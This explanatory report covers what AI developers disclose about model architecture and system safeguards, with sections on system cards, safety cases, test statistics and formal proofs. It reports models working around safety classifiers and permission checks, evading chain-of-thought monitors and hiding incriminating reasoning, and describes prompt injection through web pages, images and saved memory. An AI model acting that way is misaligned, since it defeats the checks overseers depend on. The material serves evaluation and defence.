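# What AI Developers Should Disclose About System Architecture to Support Claims of Trustworthiness

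## The parts of an AI system and the documents that describe them

AI developers publish documents to support claims that their models are safe, withstand attack, or are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers and users intend. These documents can run to hundreds of pages and contain very different kinds of facts, such as the number of layers in a model, the share of dangerous requests it refused, or the filters between it and the public. A reader needs to work out which part of the product a fact concerns before weighing it.

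Products such as ChatGPT and Claude are AI systems, which consist of a model and the software around it, including filters, monitors, tools and access rules. In this report, "architecture" means how the model itself is built: its layers, their connections and the path information takes through them.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as write, to find the prices of three printers on the web and put them in a spreadsheet. The software around the model first combines the request with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and any earlier messages. An input filter then scores the text for signs of forbidden use, such as help with a biological weapon, and can block the request if the score is high. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories.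 Filters also block some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company keeps its cybersecurity classifiers strict enough to do this because the model they guard had become better at cyberattacks.

The printer request passes, and the model starts to write. Many current models begin with a chain of thought, which is text a model writes while working towards an answer. Here it might contain a note that one shop's price leaves out tax. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its reasoning models to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and that this training teaches the models to try different strategies and catch their own mistakes. Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it.

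To open a web page, the model has to use a tool. It writes a command in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a typical set of tools: a browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. The terminal has only limited access to the network, and the software enforces that limit regardless of what the model writes.

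Tools also expose the agent to attack. A printer shop's page could contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the worker's files to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. A filter that checks only the worker's message would miss the attack.

A monitor, a separate program that is often another model, covers this later stage by examining what the model writes and does. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, and a similar one inside the company that alerts staff who can stop a job. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no aim of its own. The figure counts only what the monitor caught, so its usefulness depends on how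 much such a monitor misses.

The worker finally receives the spreadsheet, perhaps after one more filter has checked the answer.

### Inside the model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the model's outputs.

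Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, often called layers. GPT-3 had 96. Each block performs two operations. The attention operation brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "it" in a sentence can pick up information about the printer that "it" refers to. A small neural network, the feed-forward network, then transforms each token's list separately. Both operations add their result to the list they received. If *x* is a token's list of numbers on entering a block, then, leaving out some rescaling, the block computes:

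*y* = *x* + attention(*x*, earlier tokens)

*x*′ = *y* + feedforward(*y*)

The next block receives *x*′ and does the same with its own parameters. After the last block, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Each pass yields one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

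In this standard design, each pass has a fixed length. GPT-3 applied its 96 blocks in the same order however hard the question was. Later passes can use numbers stored during earlier ones, but those numbers feed only into blocks further up the stack. Only the chosen token goes back from the top of the stack to the bottom. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack can hold must therefore go through written text, which is one reason a chain of thought helps with hard problems.

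People who want to check a model's behaviour are interested in its chain of thought because some of the model's work has to appear there, where they can read it. How much has to appear depends on the architecture, and the text may not faithfully record the calculation behind it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control the content of its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

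### Facts about the model and facts about the system

Facts about the model include the number of blocks and parameters, the training data and how the model behaves with every filter switched off. Those about the system include how strict a filter is, how much a monitor covers, the network limits on a terminal and the list of approved customers.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, show why the difference matters. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted. In November, the company kept this arrangement for the next version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

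The claim that "this product blocks requests for help with dangerous biology" may be true of Fable 5.1 and false of Mythos 5.1, although both use the same model. Someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filters that block such requests, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters). A complete description of the model's architecture would not help a reader choose between Fable and Mythos, because it would be identical for both.

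Readers can also make the opposite error and take a result for the bare model as a result for the product. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra without the public version's safeguards when it measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse, and it warns that the scores measure only one layer of protection. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, improved how it handled such requests, but a customer who builds a product on the same model with a different system prompt cannot count on that improvement. Anthropic states for each test whether it used Fable or Mythos, and without that label a reader could not tell which one a score describes.

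### The first documents: datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

Three proposals for documenting AI appeared in 2018, when the typical product was a model with one narrow job. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a sheet like those supplied with electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) repeats many of the datasheet's questions, including who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it; whether it contains every possible case or only a sample; and, if it concerns people, whether the information came from them directly or through third parties. Datasheets were mainly for people who make or use datasets, though policy makers, consumer advocates and people whose data is included could also learn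 from them. Because a datasheet covers only the data that went into a model, the model itself has to be described in other documents.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2019, proposes the counterpart for models. The card has nine sections, which cover the model's identifying details, its intended use, the factors and metrics the developer chose for judging it, the training data, the test data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. "Factors" are conditions that may affect performance, such as the group of people concerned or the camera that took a picture. The card reports results separately for each group so that buyers, developers and policy makers can compare models on fairness as well as accuracy.

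According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the two sample cards in the model card proposal covered a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. The format includes little about how a model is built. The type of model is one item under "model details", next to the version, the licence and a contact address. That was probably enough for a smile detector, since a buyer could test the one thing it did. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a different concern, that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

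*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM, builds on the supplier's declaration of conformity, an often voluntary document in which a manufacturer describes a product's origins and the safety and performance tests it has undergone. A FactSheet covers an AI service, which may contain several models, and describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. The provider completes it for the customer to examine. The paper illustrates the form with two fictitious services. Of the three proposals, this one is closest to today's situation, in which a company sells access to a system and the customer never handles the model.

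### System cards, technical reports and safety frameworks

In February 2022, Nekesha Green and colleagues at Meta made the case for documenting whole systems. They pointed out that the same image classifier can serve in one system that flags harmful posts and in another that recommends posts people might like. A model card for the classifier would explain neither system. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes this argument and describes how a system card can trace a real input step by step to the system's output. OpenAI told NTIA that outsiders could reasonably expect such documents to cover use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. System cards were thus meant for a wider readership than the engineers who would build on a model.

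A technical report is a longer document that often accompanies a card. It describes, chiefly for other researchers, how a company built and trained a model and what the model can do. Any description of the architecture usually appears there, but companies can omit it, as OpenAI did in its report on GPT-4.

By late 2026, the system card had become mainly a record of safety tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: the risks named in the company's safety policy, cybersecurity, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a change log and covers the company's internal use of the models, tests of dangerous capabilities, and the safeguards against them.

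These documents contain almost nothing about architecture, even when they describe a model's behaviour at length. Anthropic's table of contents has no heading for architecture. The data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but omits the number of layers and the number of parameters. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed, although it calls their system card "lengthy".

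To understand the verdicts in a system card, a reader also needs the company's safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what it must do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. So when OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity, a reader who knows the framework can tell which duties the company has taken on, but not whether it has met them.

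Other frameworks are tied more closely to legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines broad risks such as loss of control, which includes the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* describes how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The audience for these documents includes regulators and anyone who wants to hold a company to its own rules.

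### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the thing itself that would justify that reliance. People can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does.

The literature on documentation often conflates trust with trustworthiness. Arnold and colleagues proposed FactSheets to "help increase trust in AI services", and in the same abstract wrote of making a product worthy of trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a passage that appears in NTIA's *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024), holds that "transparency increases confidence in the AI system". Transparency sometimes does increase confidence, but publishing a document does not change the system, and if the system has serious faults, a document that discloses them should reduce confidence in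 it.

A system card can lead a reader to think better of a developer's candour and worse of one of its main safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for admitting in its November card that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and for plainly reporting that both new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. The card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. He concluded from this that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most.

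## Turning a claim of trustworthiness into statements that can be checked

The statement "this model is safe" doesn't specify which harms the developer has in mind, which version of the product it covers, or how many failures would count against it, so no test result could show it to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asks developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments.

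Brundage and colleagues think that claims about AI are often too vague for outsiders to assess with the information that companies publish. In one of their examples, a developer promises to report any harmful effects of its system on society. A journalist could show that the company broke this promise by uncovering a harm that it knew about and kept quiet. Another example, a promise to act in line with society's interests, is much harder to test because people disagree about what those interests are. Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if evidence can make it more or less likely, even without settling it, and they want people's confidence to match the strength of that evidence.

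### The parts of a checkable claim

Suppose the developer of the office agent that looked up printer prices says that the agent, which can browse the web and open its user's files, is safe. To make the claim checkable, the developer first has to name a property, such as that the agent does not send a user's files to a stranger when a web page contains hidden instructions to do so. Testers can count failures once they agree on what a failure is. If the agent tries to send a file and the surrounding software blocks it, the model has failed but the product has not, so the developer has to choose which to measure. Here the developer decides to count only cases in which a file leaves the system.

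The claim also needs to specify the setting in which it applies. The developer might choose the public version of the agent, with its standard system prompt and all filters on, reading English web pages of up to 20,000 tokens. As with Fable and Mythos, the results would not apply to a version with looser safeguards.

The claim next needs a threshold, for instance that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks succeed, and a definition of what is counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model. The card reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful answers among them. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is needed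 to support a claim about what users will see.

Suppose the developer reports, as evidence, that testers showed the agent 300 web pages containing attacks and no attack succeeded. The developer also points to two safeguards. The software lets the agent send files only to addresses on an approved list, and a monitor reads the chain of thought and stops the job if the agent appears to be planning a leak.

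Some of this evidence depends on the model's architecture. If the model can take in a million tokens at once (its context length), tests on pages of 20,000 tokens cover only a small part of that range. The monitor helps only if the model has to write down enough of its plan, which depends partly on how many transformer blocks it has and whether information passes through them more than once. The approved list works the same way with any architecture. A developer making this claim should therefore publish the context length and the path information takes through the blocks, but the parameter count would add little.

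The claim that "the agent is safe" has now become the claim that, in the public version and on English pages of up to 20,000 tokens, fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of the kinds tested cause a user's file to reach a stranger.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries assemble claims like this into a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Makers of cars, health technology and high-rise buildings have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

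One common format, which Brundage and colleagues describe, has three elements: claims, arguments and evidence. A claim can depend on smaller claims, or subclaims, and a claim that the developer asserts without support is an assumption. Evidence can come from a system's design, the way its makers developed it, earlier experience, tests or formal analysis. For the office agent, the case might look like this:

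- Main claim: fewer than 1 in 100 attacks cause a user's file to reach a stranger, in the setting described.
  - Subclaim: the model rarely follows hidden instructions. Evidence: logs of what the model tried to do on the 300 test pages.
  - Subclaim: the software blocks transfers to unapproved addresses. Evidence: the code and tests of the list.
  - Subclaim: the monitor catches most attempts to leak a file through an approved address. Evidence: the share of deliberately planted attempts that it caught, and the architectural facts that limit unwritten planning.
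  - Assumptions: real attacks resemble the test attacks, and users get the same model that the testers had.

The argument is the reasoning that connects the subclaims to the main claim. For example, it might be that an attack has to get past the model and then past either the list or the monitor. Multiplying the failure rates to get a very low overall rate is valid only if the failures are independent. They may not be, since hidden text that fools the model could also fool a monitor built from a similar model.

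Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Their own example starts with the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They break this claim down into two hazards, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. For each hazard, they list the controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each.

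### How strongly evidence can support different properties

Facts such as parameter count and context length can have the strongest support. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. The public has to take a developer's word for the size of a closed model, but an inspector with access to the weights could check it in minutes. Customers can partly check context length by sending long texts. These facts provide little evidence of safety on their own and mostly help readers interpret other evidence.

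Measured performance has weaker support because a score comes from a sample of tasks. Small samples are a particular problem for comparisons. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and its developer says the new one does so half as often. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the chance is about 23%.

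A claim that a system resists a stated set of attacks is harder to support, because attackers can change their methods in response to the defence. A model that refuses a dangerous request in plain English may comply when the same request comes in another language, in code or as part of a role-play. The claim therefore has to list the attacks, and it covers only those.

Attacks by skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if their methods distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90%) as with an unsafe one (10%). If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, failure is only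 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model (15%) as with an unsafe one (10%), and readers learn very little from it. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking one they know to be unsafe. Developers often have such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report the results of attacking them.

Tendencies such as honesty are even harder to check. A false answer may be a simple mistake, so a tester needs some sign that the model could have answered correctly, such as a right answer when the question is worded differently. The situations in which a model could mislead someone are also too varied to list, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Scoring is another weakness, because tests of honesty often have to rely on people or other models to decide what counts as misleading. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and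 colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking the work of AI systems that do scientific research. It places formal proof at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments, with human judgement near the bottom and a model's own opinion last.

The claim that a model never does something has the weakest support, because a single counterexample refutes it and no number of good test results can establish it.

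### Why absence is hardest to show

A simple calculation gives the most that a clean set of tests can establish. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

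After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with an influential 1983 discussion of the problem, and notes that medical researchers later recommended reporting an upper limit on the rate of complications that had not yet occurred.

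The table applies the formula to several numbers of trials. AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean result if the system fails 1 time in 1,000 | Chance if it fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
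| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 37% |

A test that finds no failures is still useful evidence about common kinds of failure. A run of 520 trials without a failure is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 1 time in 200 as from one that fails 1 time in 100. For rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the better model. Kaur uses calculations like these to argue both against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless and against developers who read too much into them.

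*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a well-trained model may produce unsafe output about once in a million attempts, which ordinary testing will almost certainly miss. Showing that the rate is no higher than that would take about three million trials with no unsafe output. Even then, the result could not distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails very occasionally, because, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the standard method gives a lower limit of zero when a test finds no harmful samples. For harms this rare, Kaur advises developers to say that testing cannot rule them out and to name the other evidence they rely on.

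The office agent's 300 clean tests seem to barely meet its 1% threshold, and only if the tests were independent. Testers often write a few attacks and make many variations on each, and a model that resists one variation is likely to resist the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations in each group and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 300 tests carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit rises to about 1.9%, and the developer would need roughly 570 tests to bring it down to 1%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

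The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. If a model fails only on very long documents and the testers use short ones, even a million trials would not reveal the failure. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Some of this difference is expected, because most real queries are not attacks. It is unknown whether the test prompts resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

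### What mathematical proof can cover

A mathematical proof can show that no input within a defined range causes a particular failure. To verify a program formally, engineers describe the program and the desired property in mathematical language, and a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work had taken experts years. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated what these tests check as mathematical properties, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test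 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. They show that each program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, within a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. The libraries may still contain other bugs.

Such libraries can form part of the software around a model, for example by unpacking the files that an agent opens. The proofs cover only that code, not what a model writes or decides. In the office example, a developer could try to prove that the software never connects to an address outside the approved list. A successful proof would leave little doubt about that one subclaim, but it would still hold if the agent put a confidential file in an approved shared folder that a stranger can read.

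*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof covers only the specification and the model of the software that someone wrote down. The paper discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal languages, which produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result but say it does not show that the toolkit is correct. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

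Failures can also come from the code around a verified program. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in unverified connecting code, while large verified components had none. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. A developer who cites a proof should therefore say which code it covers and what that code depends on.

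Proofs about a model's own behaviour face a more basic difficulty, because nobody has a mathematical definition of honesty or of helping with a weapon. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, covers attempts to check AI agents' plans against formal rules. Translating rules from ordinary language usually produces valid formulas, but they often have the wrong meaning, so an agent could pass the check while breaking the rule its developer intended. The only approach the survey found in demonstrated commercial use checks actions as the agent takes them, which gives guarantees for one or a few steps ahead.

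### Arguments written to fit a decision

A company that has already decided to release a model can write a safety case to justify the decision. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company wanted. Suppose the office agent's developer learns that its tests support a limit of only 1.9% and raises the threshold from 1% to 2%. The finished case would look as orderly as one that had a 2% threshold from the start. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised AI safety cases along these lines, arguing that they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

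Feakins and colleagues agree that much of this describes AI safety cases so far, which mostly try to justify a finished model. They reply that a proper safety case begins when development does and collects evidence until the system is retired, including records of each hazard and what the developer did about it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made over years, not because they didn't crash in tests. As a more specific remedy, Kaur proposes that developers publish their harm categories, sampling plans and decision criteria before they decide whether to release a system. The office agent's developer could then still change its threshold, but readers would see that it had.

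Early records make it harder to adjust a safety case to fit a desired conclusion, but someone also has to be able to reject the case. Brundage and colleagues note that in industries such as nuclear power, a regulator may withhold a safety certificate until the argument satisfies it. AI developers, including OpenAI under its *Preparedness Framework*, mostly judge their own cases. For now, a dated threshold published before testing is one of the few signs readers have that a developer gathered its evidence before reaching its conclusion.

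## Choosing which architectural details to publish

The office agent's developer needed two architectural facts to support its claim: the context length and the path that information takes through the transformer blocks. Other claims need different facts, and for each fact, a developer has to weigh what readers could infer from it against what competitors would learn.

### Total and active parameters

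GPT-3 used all of its parameters for every token. Most large open-weight models now use a mixture of experts, a design that replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. In the notation used earlier for a transformer block, the second operation becomes:

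*x*′ = *y* + shared(*y*) + Σ *gᵢ* · expertᵢ(*y*)

The sum runs over the chosen experts, *gᵢ* is the weight the router gives each of them, and "shared" is an expert that processes every token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters, which are all those it stores, and its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives both for two open-weight models. The larger, V4-Pro, has one shared expert and 384 others in each block, and uses six of the 384 for each token, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active, about 3%.

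The total parameter count determines how much memory a copy of the model needs. At half a byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes, so anyone who downloaded or stole it would need a powerful server to run it. The active parameter count determines how much computation each token takes, roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. Competitors can use it to estimate what a company spends on each answer and, from the price, how much it earns.

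Neither number measures how capable a model is. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, has 13 billion active parameters, and the older V3.2 has 37 billion. V4-Flash still did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests of both models before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters, fewer than nearly all the models it was compared with. The model ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agent work.

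### Blocks, attention and context length

The number of blocks in a model helps determine how much reasoning it can do outside its chain of thought. V4-Pro has 61 blocks and V4-Flash has 43. The count alone can be misleading, because a model with recurrent depth passes information through the same blocks more than once and so can take more steps than its block count suggests. Competitors would gain little from knowing the count, since published models already cover a wide range of block counts.

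The type of attention determines how a model uses earlier text. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in long documents. DeepSeek-V4 mostly alternates between two methods that need less. One merges the stored information from every four tokens into a single entry, then selects the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Every block can also use the last 128 tokens in full.

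With a million tokens of text, the first method has 250,000 entries to choose from and uses about 0.4% of them. The second has about 7,800, each a heavily compressed summary. Suppose that at the start of a long job, a worker tells the office agent never to send files outside the company. By the end of the job, that instruction can influence the model only if the first method selects it or enough of it survives compression. A reader who knows this would want tests of whether the model still follows early instructions late in a long session. The compression may preserve those instructions well, so the design alone does not show that the model forgets them.

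A description of the attention method is among the most valuable information a developer can give a competitor. For example, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and 10% of the memory for stored entries. A developer that wants to protect its method could publish the context length, which companies advertise anyway, and say whether every block can use all the earlier text, but keep the details of the compression private.

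### Input and output types

A model may accept text, images, sound or video, and may produce some of these as well as commands for tools. Each type of input gives attackers another way in. If the office agent reads images, a shop could hide instructions in a picture of its price list, where a filter that checks only text would miss them. A reader who knows the input types can look for tests of each. The GPT-6 Astra system card, for example, includes tests in which a forbidden request combines text with an image.

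A list of input types does not show how often such attacks succeed, but publishing it reveals almost nothing new, since customers can find out for themselves which files a product accepts.

### Memory and channels between copies

Using a deployed model normally leaves its parameters unchanged. If a product can recall something from last week, the surrounding software has usually saved it, for example in a file of notes added to later prompts. This memory can prolong an attack. A web page that the office agent reads on Monday might cause it to save a false note about where to send invoices, and the agent might act on that note on Thursday. A test that starts with an empty memory each time would miss this failure.

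Readers need to know what a system saves, for how long, and who can inspect or delete it. This matters most for products that run continuously, such as dots, the "always-on agents" that OpenAI has built on GPT-6 Astra. Memory can also support safeguards such as OpenAI's safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations.

Not all stored data is memory in this sense. DeepSeek's software saves attention entries to disk to avoid recomputing them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The new request already contains that text, so the saved entries give the model no extra information. If a developer reports only that its system "stores state between sessions", readers cannot tell whether it stores entries like these or notes that carry information from one session to the next.

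Developers can also run many copies of a model on one job, with one copy planning and others searching or writing code. If the copies exchange written messages, a monitor can read them and investigators can search them later, but if they exchange internal numbers instead, there is no readable message to check. Readers who know which kind of channel the copies use can judge whether a text-based monitor could work at all, though they can't rule out coordination by other routes, such as files that several copies can edit. Developers could disclose the kind of channel without revealing how they divide work among copies, which is what competitors would want to know.

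### Several models behind one product name

"Routing" can also mean choosing between whole models. A company can send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large model, and sell both under one name. If it publishes safety scores only for the large model, readers learn little about the safety of the answers that many customers receive.

A single model can run in several ways. DeepSeek-V4 has three levels of reasoning effort, and its headline results come from the highest, for which DeepSeek adds an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for another Chinese open-weight model, says that the model would start with only maximum effort and gain lower settings later. A model can also change after launch. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions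 than the ones it first launched.

Developers should publish each score with the exact model, version and effort level used, and say when the product switches between them. They could do so without revealing what share of requests goes to the cheaper model, a figure that would help competitors estimate their costs.

### The model it descends from

Developers often build a new model from an old one. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers initialised Solar Open 2 with selected weights from Solar Open 1. They kept the 48 blocks and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and raised the number of experts per block from 128 to 320.

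Readers who know which older model a system was developed from can check for inherited problems. If someone planted false data in the older model's training set, its effects could survive in the newer one. Test results for the older model may also suggest weaknesses to check, but they cannot replace new tests, because later training can remove old problems and introduce others.

A model can also acquire behaviour from models with which it shares no weights. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to imitate them. A full account of that model's origins would include the specialists. Such an account would also reveal to competitors whether a company had paid for a new base model (the result of the first and largest stage of training) or reworked an old one.

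### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from two published numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

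6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of 10²⁵ operations, a threshold in European law. The table shows the same calculation for the two DeepSeek-V4 models and for the model in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), an earlier Moonshot AI report.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
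| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |

For three of these models, the estimate is far enough below the threshold that small errors don't matter. V4-Pro's estimate is too close to the threshold to tell whether the model crosses it. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also covers only pretraining, the first stage, and DeepSeek used more compute afterward to train its specialists and combine them. Only DeepSeek can provide the total, and publishing it would show whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold.

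Kimi K3 shows how quickly models can reach this range. It has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to *Kimi K3* in Diogenes's research notes. Training a model with that many active parameters passes 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2 was trained on.

A second method estimates total compute from the hardware. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built for a South Korean government project, gives a budget of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. If we assume for simplicity that each chip completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer that publishes the numbers needed for both methods lets outsiders check one estimate against the other.

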